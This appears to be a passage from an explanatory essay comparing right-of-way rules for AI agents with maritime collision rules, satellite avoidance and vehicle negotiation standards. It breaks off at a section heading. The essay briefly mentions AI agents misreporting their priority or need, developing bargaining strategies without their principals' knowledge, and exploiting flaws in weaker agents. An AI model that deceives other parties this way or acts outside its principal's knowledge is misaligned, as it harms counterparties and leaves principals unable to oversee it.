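# Right-of-way rules for AI agents of unequal capability in shared markets and networks

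## What is a right-of-way rule, and what would it settle between AI agents?

A right-of-way rule determines which of two parties must yield when both cannot proceed at once. Ships and road traffic have long depended on such rules. The same problem now arises in software, because people and companies have begun to hand errands to AI agents, and two agents can need the same thing at the same moment. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as bargaining or fetching data, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Most current agents consist of a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks that loop into planning a step, acting with the available tools, and observing the result before planning again.

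Suppose a small museum keeps its catalogue on a server that can deliver 20 pages a second. A student's agent requests 20 pages at the same moment that a data company's agent requests 400. A right-of-way rule would decide which agent goes first. If the company's agent does, it finishes after 20 seconds and the student's after 21. If the student's agent does, it finishes after one second and the company's after 21. The server does the same work either way, but going second delays the company's agent by only one second and the student's by 20.

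The figures are invented, but the proportion is plausible. Web platforms report that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that most of the automated load on websites still comes from programs collecting training data, rather than from agents running errands for users.

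With no rule at all, both agents may send everything at once and choke the server, or both may hold back while it idles. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) strips the problem to its bones: at every time step, several agents decide without communicating whether to request one unit of a resource with fixed capacity. Everyone asking is a bad outcome and so is nobody asking. Take two identical agents and room for one. If each requests with probability *p*, independently of the other, exactly one of them requests with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one half. So they waste at least half the rounds on average, whatever *p* they use. A rule that puts one of them first wastes none. (Agents with a memory of earlier rounds could do better by taking turns, but then they have arrived at a right-of-way rule of their own.)

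The museum's server is a small commons, meaning a resource that many parties use and no single user controls. Sea lanes, marketplaces and networks are larger ones. A right-of-way rule sets the order in which parties use a commons but doesn't limit how much they use in total. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents sharing a daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its own task, so the credits run out well before the reset and all the agents stall, including those that used little. Ranking the agents would only determine which of them stall, and keeping the credits from running out early would take a quota or a price.

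The names for the two roles come from the international collision regulations, whose text appears in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), an official American edition. The give-way party must keep clear by "early and substantial action". The stand-on party must continue predictably while the other keeps clear, as a ship does by holding its course and speed, so having priority also carries a duty. If the company's agent must give way at the museum, it pauses before the server is overloaded. The student's agent fetches its 20 pages at a steady rate and may not use the opening to fetch 300.

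Some right-of-way rules need little policing because they are conventions. A convention is a shared pattern of behaviour that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do, like driving on the left in Britain. A right-of-way rule can be a convention, a law, or something in between. *The Highway Code*, the rulebook for roads in England, Scotland and Wales, uses "must" for legal requirements. Ignoring a "should" is not an offence in itself, but a court may consider it when deciding who was liable for a crash.

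Two purchasing agents competing for the last unit of a shop's stock face a harsher version of the museum's problem, because the agent that yields gets nothing rather than just having to wait briefly. Such clashes are still rare. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in total over the same shopping days a year earlier, so the agents' share was about 0.05 per cent. Only 23 per cent of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*.

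### Three grounds for choosing who yields

A rule has to pick the give-way party by some feature of the case. One such feature is the situation: who is where, and who came first. A queue at a baker's works this way. So does the ordinary duty of a turning driver not to cut across a vehicle going straight on, which Rule H3 of *The Highway Code* applies to cyclists and horse riders as well. Between two cars, neither driver has a lasting claim, and the one who waits at this junction may be the one going ahead at the next. The obvious situational rule for software is first come, first served. Its weakness is that an agent with faster hardware comes first nearly every time. A situational rule treats two parties evenly only if they swap positions now and then, and a large capability gap stops them from swapping. (A capability gap is a difference between agents in skill, speed, information or number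 that affects what each can obtain.)

Right of way can also depend on declared status. A status signal is a visible or verifiable sign that a party is in a condition that changes others' duties toward it, such as an ambulance siren. *Normative active inference* (2025) models the siren's effect on a simulated self-driving car that normally keeps its lane. The siren shifts the car's preferences so that moving over outweighs the lane rule, even if some other drivers honk. The same ambulance waits at red lights when it drives back to its garage with the siren off. At sea, status signals mostly mark ships that are hampered, for instance by a breakdown or the work they are doing.

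Rules of this sort work only as well as the signal they depend on. *The Highway Code* reminds readers that a person's impaired sight, hearing or mobility may not be obvious, in which case a driver cannot respond to it. The signal can also be false, since an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its priority or need, as Reid and colleagues point out.

A rule can also assign duties by general capability, regardless of positions and signals at the time. Rule H1 of *The Highway Code* places the greatest responsibility on those in charge of the vehicles that can do the greatest harm. Drivers of lorries, buses and cars have the most responsibility, and cyclists in turn have a responsibility toward pedestrians. This duty to take care is looser than a duty to yield, so H1 alone would not determine whether a lorry driver or a cyclist goes first at a junction.

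Without a rule, the weaker party tends to yield to the stronger. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) examines encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian, with a scoring system that penalises the pedestrian more heavily for a collision. From identical starting conditions, the vehicle is more likely to pass first. The paper treats this as effective coordination, and collisions followed when a player failed to respect the other's advantage. Letting the stronger party go first prevents crashes, but so does a rule that makes it wait, so a concern for safety alone won't protect the weaker party. Choosing between them requires some further reason.

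### What "unequal" means for AI agents

A right-of-way rule based on capability assumes that somebody can tell which party is stronger. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; current revision August 2026) gives the most careful breakdown of the differences between AI agents, sorting them into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability means having an agent at all. It depends on structural conditions (someone offers the agent, the law permits it, and the infrastructure exists to run it) and on accessibility, which covers cost, digital literacy, language and ease of use. A working agent requires surrounding software and the expertise to deploy it, as well as access to a language model. A right-of-way rule between agents can't help people who don't have one. It could even hurt them if a shop or public office served agents first and made human visitors wait.

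Sharp and colleagues divide an agent's quality into five parts: core intelligence, speed and throughput, reliability, the use of outside tools, and disposition (its behavioural tendencies). An agent that does well on one may do poorly on another. The researchers expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, and disposition to matter more as agents meet each other more often. An aggressive disposition may help in a negotiation but do damage in customer service. A lorry outweighs a bicycle wherever the two meet, but which of two agents is stronger can depend on the contest. An agent that reasons well but slowly might win a negotiation and lose a race for the museum's server. A rule based on capability would have to specify which capability, and probably a different one for each kind of contest.

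Another difference is quantity, the number of agents that one principal can run. Several limited agents can outperform a single better one, though the benefit of adding more may fall sharply when the agents are very alike. Quantity is a problem for right-of-way rules because a rich principal can buy more agents. If the museum's server gives every agent an equal turn and the data company splits its job among 49 agents, the company gets 49 turns out of 50. Giving each *principal* equal turns would reduce the company's share to half, but the server would need a way to identify which agents belong to whom.

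Sharp and colleagues treat dependence as something that magnifies these gaps, not as a fourth dimension, because people with few alternatives rely more on their agents and suffer more when an agent performs poorly or fails. They also argue that agents differ from earlier technology because a principal can delegate work to many of them in parallel and because they can compete directly with one another. They do not assume that the result must be unfair, since cheap and capable consumer agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate for people who now do none of this. They leave open which gaps would be unacceptable, noting that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers.

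### Exploitation and fair advantage

A stronger agent earns some of its gains by doing better work. It exploits a weaker agent when it gains from that agent's errors, slowness or ignorance, at that agent's expense. Philosophers usually add that the advantage must be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) contrasts exploitation with a chess player's use of a weakness in an opponent's defence, which nobody condemns. Both players agreed to play a game in which finding weaknesses is the point.

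Outside such games, a rough test of fairness is whether an agent would still gain if the other party had the same information, the same time to respond and other trading options. For example, a purchasing agent that checks 200 sellers pays less than agents that check five. The low-priced seller knows its own price and is content with it, so the agent would still gain under the test, and the saving is a fair reward for searching.

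The encyclopedia takes an example of exploitation from John Locke. Locke thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies, because the going rate there is higher. But he thought it unjust to demand 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100 just because the buyer is the captain of a ship in distress. The seller couldn't get 5,000 pounds if a second anchor-seller were alongside. Even at that price, the captain is better off with the anchor than without it. Philosophers call such cases mutually beneficial exploitation, as distinct from harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before.

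*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which divided the Singapore Court of Appeal, falls between the two. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and accidentally cut its own price-quoting program off from outside market data, and orders on the exchange thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover the Ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,093 Bitcoin, when it would have received about 12 at the going rate.

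Quoine reversed the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. Four of the five appeal judges held Quoine liable for the reversal, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The majority asked whether the programmer had set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from the mistake. They upheld the trial judge's finding that the programmer had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against the unexpected, and that his choice was opportunistic but not sinister. The test of equal information and time gives a different answer, since hardly anyone who could see the market would pay 250 times the going rate. Reasonable people could still disagree about the case, because the exchange made the original mistake and B2C2 had not outwitted anybody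 with its program.

The majority's question suits a deterministic program because the program always gives the same output for the same input, so the programmer in effect chose the output. It suits AI agents badly because, as Reid and colleagues describe, their bargaining strategies can emerge while they are running, possibly without their principals' knowledge. One such strategy is to find a flaw in the other agent and exploit it. A court may then find that nobody had a guilty intention. Right-of-way rules have some appeal because they don't depend on intention. When two motor vessels cross, for example, the master who has the other ship to starboard must keep clear, whatever he intended.

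The appeal is weaker in bargaining because one side can profit from a bad bargain, whereas both sides lose in a collision. "Everyone suffers when road collisions occur", in the words of Rule H1, and a ship's master who ignores the rules at sea risks his own ship. Suppose a seller would accept 60 pounds for an item and a buyer would pay up to 100. The surplus, or total gain from the trade, is 40 pounds, and bargaining divides it. At a price of 80, each side gains 20. If the seller's agent is the better negotiator and gets 98, the seller gains 38 and the buyer 2. If the buyer's agent blunders and pays 110, the seller gains 50 and the buyer loses 10. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that some leading models consistently dominate and exploit weaker ones in negotiation games.

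The case of the museum's server falls between those of the ship and the sale. If both agents flood the server until it fails, both lose, so the company has its own reason to accept a rule. If the company's agent merely crowds out the student's while the server keeps running, only the student loses. A rule that made the company's agent wait in the second case, or held the seller's agent to 80 pounds, would take from the stronger side something it could otherwise keep, and fear of a crash would give it no reason to comply.

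## How do the rules at sea decide which vessel gives way?

Two ships' masters who might collide have a reason to accept a rule, but they need one that both will interpret the same way in the few minutes available. The *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1972) contains the present rules, which seafarers call the COLREGs and which replaced a 1960 set in July 1977. They apply to every vessel, from a supertanker to a rowing boat, on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can use. Port and river authorities may make their own special rules, but these must stay as close as possible to the international ones.

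Rules 1 to 19 determine which vessel gives way, and the last amendments to affect them date from 2001. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has since amended other parts of the treaty. The 2007 amendments concern distress signals (IMO, 2010), and another set added audits of how well governments carry out the treaty (IMO, 2016). The agency's current edition, *COLREG* (2026), leaves the duties in Rules 1 to 7 unchanged.

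The phrase "right of way" appears nowhere in these rules. They give each vessel a duty instead.

### Duties set by position

The duties begin once there is a risk of collision. Under Rule 7, the officer on watch takes repeated compass bearings of the approaching vessel and must assume a risk if the bearings do not appreciably change. If another ship stays to the north-east while the distance shrinks, both ships are on course to reach the same point at the same time. An officer in any doubt must also assume a risk.

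Which vessel gives way depends partly on the angle of approach. Under Rule 13, a vessel that overtakes another must keep clear of it. Overtaking means coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other vessel's beam, the line that points straight out from its side. The duty lasts until the overtaking vessel is past and clear, even if the two appear to be crossing in the meantime. Under Rule 14, two power-driven vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard, so neither is the stand-on vessel. Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and, if it can, avoids passing ahead of the other. Two sailing vessels follow a separate rule based on the wind.

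The lights that ships carry make all this readable at night. A red light covers an arc on the port side and a green one covers the matching arc to starboard, each running from dead ahead to 22.5 degrees behind the beam. A white stern light fills the remaining 135 degrees. An officer who comes up on another ship and sees only its stern light is therefore overtaking. In a crossing, the officer who sees the other's red light must give way, while the other officer sees green and stands on. No message has to pass between them. (There is an exception in narrow channels, where a ship that needs the vessel ahead to make room must ask by whistle and wait for a whistle of agreement.)

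The rules also deal with an officer who misjudges the angle. Anyone unsure whether they are overtaking must assume that they are, and anyone unsure whether a meeting is head-on must assume that it is. Either assumption gives that officer a duty to act, so if two officers read the same encounter differently, it is more likely that both ships will keep clear than that both will hold course and speed.

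Records for two merchant ships suggest that vessels take turns at giving way in crossings but not in overtaking. Fraunhofer CML (2025), a German maritime research centre, sorted a year of encounters for the container ship Maersk Brownsville from tracking data. In 22 crossings it had to give way 10 times and stand on 12 times, but it was the give-way party in 233 of 283 overtaking encounters. For the bulk carrier Weser Stahl, a second Fraunhofer CML report (2025) has nearly the reverse: it was the stand-on party in 93 of 112 overtakings. (It had only eight crossings.)

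Rule 13 requires a ship overtaking another to keep out of its way. The rule doesn't mention speed as a ground for yielding, but a ship has to be faster to overtake, so the faster ship nearly always has to give way. Container ships, for example, tend to be faster than bulk carriers, so they are usually the ones that yield when one overtakes the other. Among AI agents, first come, first served has the opposite effect, and the slower agent nearly always has to yield.

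### Early action and a steady course

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to act early and substantially. Under Rule 8, any change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar, and the vessel should avoid a series of small changes. If it turned by three degrees every minute, the other ship's crew would struggle to tell that it was giving way.

Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel's duties change as the ships get closer. At first it must keep its course and speed, because a turn to the wrong side could cancel the other ship's manoeuvre. It may act alone as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action. If the ships are so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best help to avoid one. The give-way vessel must still keep out of the way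 throughout.

A power-driven vessel standing on in a crossing has the other ship on its port side. If it acts in the middle stage, Rule 17 requires it not to turn to port if it can avoid doing so. The late give-way vessel would naturally turn to starboard to pass behind, so if the stand-on vessel had turned to port, the two would have turned toward each other.

The rule specifies no distances, and it would be hard to add any. Under the IMO's manoeuvring standards, a ship in a hard turn may travel forward up to 4.5 times its own length before it has turned 90 degrees. That is 1,350 metres for a 300-metre ship, and a motor boat needs a tiny fraction of that. The stand-on vessel must therefore act much earlier when the vessel that should have given way is a large ship, and a boat's skipper has to judge when to act without knowing how that ship handles.

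Rule 2 applies alongside all the others. Its first part leaves masters, crews and owners answerable for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances require, so obeying the steering rules to the letter is not a complete defence. Its second part requires them to take account of special circumstances, including "the limitations of the vessels involved", that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. It permits departures only for that purpose, so a master can't ignore Rule 15 to save time.

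### Where capability comes in

Several rules in the COLREGs depend directly on what a vessel can do, although summaries often say that capability plays no part. Under the crossing rule, however, a 300-metre ship has to keep clear of a small motor boat on its starboard side.

The most important rule is Rule 18, which ranks vessels by status. A power-driven vessel keeps clear of a sailing vessel, and both keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing. All three keep clear of a vessel "not under command", which cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of some exceptional circumstance, and of a vessel "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre" by its work, such as laying a cable or launching aircraft. Seaplanes on the water rank lowest and must in general keep well clear of all other vessels. So must wing-in-ground craft, which skim just above the surface, when they take off, land or fly.

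Rule 18 protects vessels that have difficulty getting out of the way, and being small or slow isn't enough to qualify. For example, a boat counts as fishing if its nets or trawls restrict its movement, but a boat trailing lines that don't restrict it is treated as an ordinary motor boat. Among AI agents, the closest equivalent to a protected vessel would be an agent that cannot pause or withdraw, perhaps because it is halfway through a payment. An agent that merely runs on a cheaper model would be more like a slow motor boat, so a faithful copy of Rule 18 would not protect it.

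Hampered vessels have to signal their condition. One that is "not under command" shows two red lights, one above the other, or two balls by day. The status comes from the vessel's condition, so a ship that has lost its steering is not under command even if its lights have failed too. The one exception is a deep ship with little water to spare, which the rules call "constrained by her draught". Other vessels must avoid impeding it if circumstances allow, but only if it displays the proper signal, which Rule 28 makes optional.

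Capability also affects what a crew must know. The COLREGs require a vessel with working radar to use it properly, including long-range scanning and systematic plotting of what it detects, but they don't require a vessel without radar to buy it. A crew with radar therefore can't plead ignorance of something the radar would have shown. It must also allow for the radar's weaknesses when choosing a safe speed, because the factors listed in Rule 6 include the possibility that radar will miss small vessels at an adequate range.

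Small boats face looser signalling rules. A power-driven vessel under 12 metres may show one all-round white light instead of separate masthead and stern lights, and its sidelights need to be visible for only one mile, against three for a ship of 50 metres or more. A sailing boat under 7 metres may use a torch if proper lights are impracticable. Except when diving, boats under 12 metres need not display the signals for being not under command or restricted in manoeuvring. This spares their owners trouble and expense, but other vessels may be unable to tell that a 10-metre boat has broken down, even though they owe it the same room as a broken-down tanker.

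In confined waters, the rules instead restrict small craft and sailing vessels. Rule 9 forbids vessels under 20 metres, and sailing vessels of any size, to impede a ship that can safely navigate only within a narrow channel. Rule 10 also forbids them to impede power-driven vessels following a traffic lane, which is a marked one-way route through busy waters. In exchange, small craft may use the inshore zones beside the lanes, which larger ships must normally stay out of.

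Rule 18 and the rule for narrow channels both tend to place the duty to keep clear on the vessel with more room to adapt. At sea, a container ship gives way to a trawler with its nets down, which has few ways to avoid the ship. In a dredged channel, the container ship has nowhere else to go, so a small boat that can use the shallows keeps clear of it. The crossing rule doesn't follow this pattern, since it could make the container ship turn for a nimble boat in open water, but two strangers can apply it at a glance.

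### One ship and one boat

The table shows how the duty to give way shifts between the 300-metre ship and a 12-metre motor boat. Both are under power unless otherwise noted. In all but the last two cases, they are in open water and in sight of each other.

| Encounter | Who must keep clear | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, with the boat on the ship's starboard side | Ship | 15 |
| Crossing, with the ship on the boat's starboard side | Boat | 15 |
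| Ship overtakes boat | Ship | 13 |
| Boat overtakes ship | Boat | 13 |
| Crossing, with the boat under sail and its engine off | Ship, from either side | 18 |
| Boat overtakes ship under sail | Boat | 13 |
| Ship is not under command | Boat, whether under power or sail | 18 |
| Narrow channel that the ship cannot safely leave | Boat must leave room early; the ship keeps its ordinary duties too | 8 and 9 |
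| Fog, with neither in sight of the other | Both must navigate with caution | 19 |

The boat is the same size in the first two rows, and its skipper could move from one to the other on the same afternoon by turning for home. Hoisting sails and stopping the engine makes a larger difference, because the ship must then keep clear in a crossing from either side. If the engine is still driving the boat with the sails up, the boat counts as power-driven and must display a black cone, point down, to inform other crews. A boat under sail must still keep clear when it is overtaking, because Rule 13 overrides the status ranking.

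The channel is the hardest case. The boat's duty not to impede the ship is different from a duty to give way, and it starts sooner. The boat has to act early enough for the ship to pass safely, ideally before any risk of collision exists. If the skipper misjudges this and crosses close ahead, on the ship's starboard side, the boat still has its duty under Rule 9. But Rule 8 leaves the ship fully obliged to follow the steering rules, so the ship must also try to keep out of the way as a crossing vessel. These overlapping duties may be untidy, but they stop the ship's officer from acting as if the ship had sole right to the channel.

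Rules 12 to 18, which assign the give-way and stand-on roles, apply only to vessels that can see each other. When fog prevents this, Rule 19 applies instead and neither vessel has priority. A crew that knows of another ship by radar alone must work out whether a risk of collision exists and, if so, take avoiding action in good time. A crew that hears a fog signal ahead must normally slow to the minimum speed at which the ship still steers. The drafters assigned priority only where each side can see what the other is and what it is doing. AI agents often know less than that about each other when they meet, and the equivalent of Rule 19 would be for both to slow down.

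At exactly 12 metres, the boat is too long for the signalling exemptions, so it must show the two red lights if its engine dies. The ship then has to keep clear, just as the boat would if the ship broke down.

### How well the rules work

Most recorded encounters between ships pass without a breach. Fraunhofer CML's software flagged 8 of the Maersk Brownsville's 305 encounters as non-compliant, five of them the ship's own fault, along with two near misses. It flagged 5 of the Weser Stahl's 120 encounters as non-compliant, all the other vessel's fault. The non-compliant encounters make up about 3 per cent of the combined total. However, the data cover only two ships in one year, and the software had to use thresholds that are not in the COLREGs. For example, it flagged one vessel for overtaking the Weser Stahl at less than 300 metres, a figure that appears in no rule.

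A study of a year's traffic in the port of Rotterdam, *Ship behavior during encounters in ports and waterways based on AIS data*, found that about 14 per cent of overtaking ships took no evasive action. Some of them may already have been on a safe course. All these figures come from AIS, the automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's identity, position and movement by radio. Many small boats don't carry it, so such studies cover encounters between merchant ships and reveal little about how those ships treat a 12-metre boat.

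*The Use of Automatic Identification System Data*, by Rowell, notes that violations of the COLREGs precede most collisions. Rowell suggests that either the safety culture in shipping is poor or the rules no longer match what competent mariners do. In Puget Sound, on the American west coast, Rowell found no close encounters at all. Violations can be rare across all encounters and still precede most collisions, because the encounters that end in collision are not a random sample.

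On the night of 20 August 2006, the passenger ferry Pride of Bilbao encountered the 25-foot yacht Ouzo, which was sailing south of the Isle of Wight with three men aboard. The ferry's watchkeepers saw the yacht only at the last moment and turned. The officer believed the yacht had come through safely, and the ferry carried on to Spain. All three men on the yacht died. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded in its 2007 report that the ferry had either struck the yacht or passed so close that its wash swamped it.

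A power-driven ship must keep clear of a yacht under sail, so the COLREGs required the ferry to give way to the Ouzo. The rule did not protect the yacht because a crew can give way only to a vessel it has noticed. A collision hurts both ships when they are of similar size, but a ferry can sink a small yacht without the ferry's crew being sure that anything has happened. When vessels are this unequal, the stronger side's reason to take care has to come from law, training and conscience rather than from fear of damage to its own ship.

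Small-boat sailors informally follow the "big boat rule," or law of gross tonnage, which is to stay out of the way of anything much bigger, whatever the COLREGs provide. The simulated pedestrians tended to do the same when they met vehicles. A boat that changes course while the ship is still far off, before any risk of collision exists, breaks no written rule. But if it waits until the ship must give way and then dodges, it breaks its duty to hold course and may steer into the path of the ship's own turn. The habit is a sensible way to stay alive, but if it were a formal rule, the ship's officer could not predict what the boat would do, because "much bigger" has no agreed meaning.

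Among merchant ships, size seems to matter less. *Know your safety indicator* measured how close ships pass in front of one another's bows. The distance depended strongly on whether the ships were in open or restricted waters, and not on their dimensions or speed. Passenger ships crossed closest. This is some evidence that merchant ships don't generally give way to larger ones, but it can't show whether yachts and motor boats do.

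A more ordinary problem is that the rules put no numbers on "early", "substantial", "safe speed" or "ample time". *Maritime Traffic Situations in Bornholmsgat* describes how the stand-on officer must trust the other officer and wait, but the rules don't specify when the other vessel should turn. The paper cites a 1989 study by Habberley and Taylor in which officers timed their manoeuvres by distance or by time to collision. Each officer was consistent from one situation to the next, but officers differed from one another, so two of them could still surprise each other.

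Courts fill some of the gaps in the rules after collisions occur. In the most important recent case, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving the dredged channel at Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, in 2015 when it collided with the tanker Alexandra 1, which was waiting to enter. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that the crossing rule, rather than the narrow-channel rule, applies until the incoming ship is on its final approach to the entrance. Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, list this decision with others that rank one rule above another, including Kiveli v Afina I (2025), which put the head-on rule above the crossing rule.

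Meetings of three vessels pose a harder problem. The steering rules cover pairs of vessels and, as Verma and colleagues point out, don't rank overlapping duties. If one vessel is crossing from a ship's port side and another from starboard, the ship is the stand-on vessel toward the first and must hold its course, but it is the give-way vessel toward the second and should probably turn, so it can't do both. Rule 8 mentions the problem only in passing, when it recommends a change of course alone where this does not lead to another close-quarters situation. Otherwise, mariners have to rely on seamanship and Rule 2.

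Experienced officers cope with this by watching the whole scene and slowing down early. Software needs a more explicit procedure, so Verma and colleagues propose nine steps for it to follow in order. It first checks for immediate danger, then considers the status of the vessels, visibility, channels and lanes, and then the type of encounter. In the later steps it resolves conflicts, chooses a safe action, signals it and logs the reasoning so that a court could follow each decision.

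The approach is sensible, but the ladder ranks vessel status above the rules on channels, lanes and overtaking, whereas Rule 18 puts status below them by making an exception where Rules 9, 10 and 13 require something else. Applied in order, the ladder could give a sailing boat priority over the ship it is overtaking, unless the later step for conflicts caught the mistake. The researchers tested the scheme on three scenarios they had written themselves, which shows that it can work but not how often it would fail. If specialists find it this hard to order the rules of a mature system, a few principles are unlikely to produce a clear ranking for AI agents, especially in a marketplace where dozens may meet at once.

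### Ships without a crew

The IMO has recently had to decide whether ships under software control should have their own place in this scheme. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers cargo ships with functions that run autonomously or under remote control, whether or not people are aboard.

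The code leaves Rules 1 to 19 unchanged and gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. They must comply with the COLREGs, and a navigation system that handles collision avoidance must be able to follow them. An autonomous ship that meets the motor boat therefore has the same duties as any other power-driven vessel, and the boat's skipper doesn't need to know who or what is steering it.

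Having no crew is a design choice, so it can hardly count as the "exceptional circumstance" required for a vessel to be classed as "not under command". A failure of the navigation system might well qualify if the ship could no longer manoeuvre. To make such cases rare, the code requires backup states that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its approved limits. These states must keep the ship from harming others.

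People remain responsible for every ship under the code. Each ship has a human master, who must be able to intervene and may work from a control centre ashore if nobody is on board. Only one master may be in charge at any moment. The controls for overriding the navigation system must be simple, independent of that system and immediate in effect, and the ship must store data for at least 30 days so that investigators can reconstruct what it did. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the code, which defines an autonomous process as one that determines its actions without human intervention, yet requires people to supervise and be ready to take over. Friedman doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist under it. This hardly matters for the other vessel, which needs the ship to make the right manoeuvre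 and somebody to be accountable if it does not.

The IMO's code for autonomous ships is voluntary for now. It took effect on 1 July 2026 as guidance that governments may try out, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The Maritime Safety Committee plans to start on a framework for gathering experience in December 2026, write a binding version of the code from 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations called those dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target. The COLREGs, however, are mandatory, and they already apply to an autonomous cargo ship because it is a vessel like any other.

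The code also doesn't define the vague terms. Changes of course should be "timely", for instance, but the code doesn't give a number of minutes. A designer has to pick one, and two designers may pick differently, much as Habberley and Taylor's officers did. With software, one designer's choice can also end up on hundreds of ships.

### From ships to satellites

Space operators have already tried to borrow from the rules at sea because they had little else to guide them. In September 2019, no rule determined whether the European Space Agency's Aeolus satellite or one of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites should move out of the other's path. The agency moved Aeolus after a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept SpaceX staff from seeing updated warnings.

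In March 2021 SpaceX and NASA signed an agreement with the same two duties as Rules 16 and 17. SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites, which can dodge automatically. NASA agrees not to move its own spacecraft unless SpaceX tells it otherwise, so that the two don't manoeuvre into each other. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, went further when it updated its guidelines in 2023, basing the duty to move on how well each spacecraft can manoeuvre. Like Rule 18, the guidelines put the burden on the more capable party.

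The sea's rules based on position have not carried over to space. "Starboard" means little when two objects approach each other at 10 kilometres a second and their operators decide what to do hours or days ahead, using tracking data with wide margins of error. Rules based on status carry over more easily but work differently. A dead satellite, like a ship that has lost its steering, cannot get out of the way, but it shows no lights, so operators must learn of its condition from a catalogue.

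Ranking by ability also can't decide who gives way when the abilities are equal. For two equally agile motor vessels, the crossing rule decides which one gives way, without any need for them to communicate. Equally agile satellites have no such rule, so their operators still have to contact each other and agree on who will move.

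## How do connected vehicles announce their plans and agree who yields?

Satellite operators may have hours to agree on who will move, but two cars on a motorway have a few seconds, so their software has to settle this by radio. It uses vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, in which vehicles exchange short messages with each other, with roadside equipment and with other road users who carry a suitable device.

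Drivers announce their plans with indicator lights. A flashing indicator shows that a car may be about to move over, but it doesn't show when or how fast, and the driver may have forgotten to switch it off. A V2X message can contain the car's planned path.

### From position reports to negotiation

V2X messages come in three layers. In the simplest, status sharing, a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and heading several times a second. In the second, intent sharing, it also broadcasts its planned actions so that others need not guess them. For a car, these are its path over the next few seconds. In the third, vehicles negotiate a manoeuvre that needs the help of at least one other vehicle.

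The European standards body ETSI describes a fourth layer, for messages from senders with special authority, in its preparatory report *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024). A police car or an ambulance on a rescue mission could use such a message to clear a corridor, but only with permission from the relevant authority. The receiving car's software would still check the message before acting on it.

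The standards for these layers are at different stages, and so is their use on the road.

| Layer | State of the standards | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status sharing | Finished in Europe and the United States | Production cars, mainly for warnings |
| Intent sharing | Optional in the American negotiation standard and in the newer version of Europe's status message | Road tests and simulations |
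| Negotiated manoeuvres | American standard finished in 2023; European one still in progress in January 2026 | Simulations, test tracks and trials |

SAE International, an engineering association that writes many of the car industry's standards, published the American standard, J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, in 2023. ETSI's counterpart is the draft TS 103 561. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, 2026) describes that draft as ongoing and reports a test of its messages on a proving ground. In the test, a neighbouring car announced its intention to cut in, and a prototype driving itself in highway mode slowed down to open a gap.

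The systems sold to ordinary buyers are much simpler. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* lists warnings of traffic jams, accidents, roadworks and approaching emergency vehicles. The company has built about 2.3 million cars in Europe with this equipment, according to eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*. China has more than 11,000 roadside units, but only around 4 per cent of vehicles there had vehicle-to-everything (V2X) equipment in 2025, according to TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026). If 4 per cent of the cars on a road had it, the chance that two randomly chosen cars both had it would be 1 in 625.

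Two cars with V2X may be unable to communicate directly, because Europe and China have mostly adopted different radio systems. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) puts the cellular type that China uses at 82 per cent of the units shipped in 2025.

### One lane change, message by message

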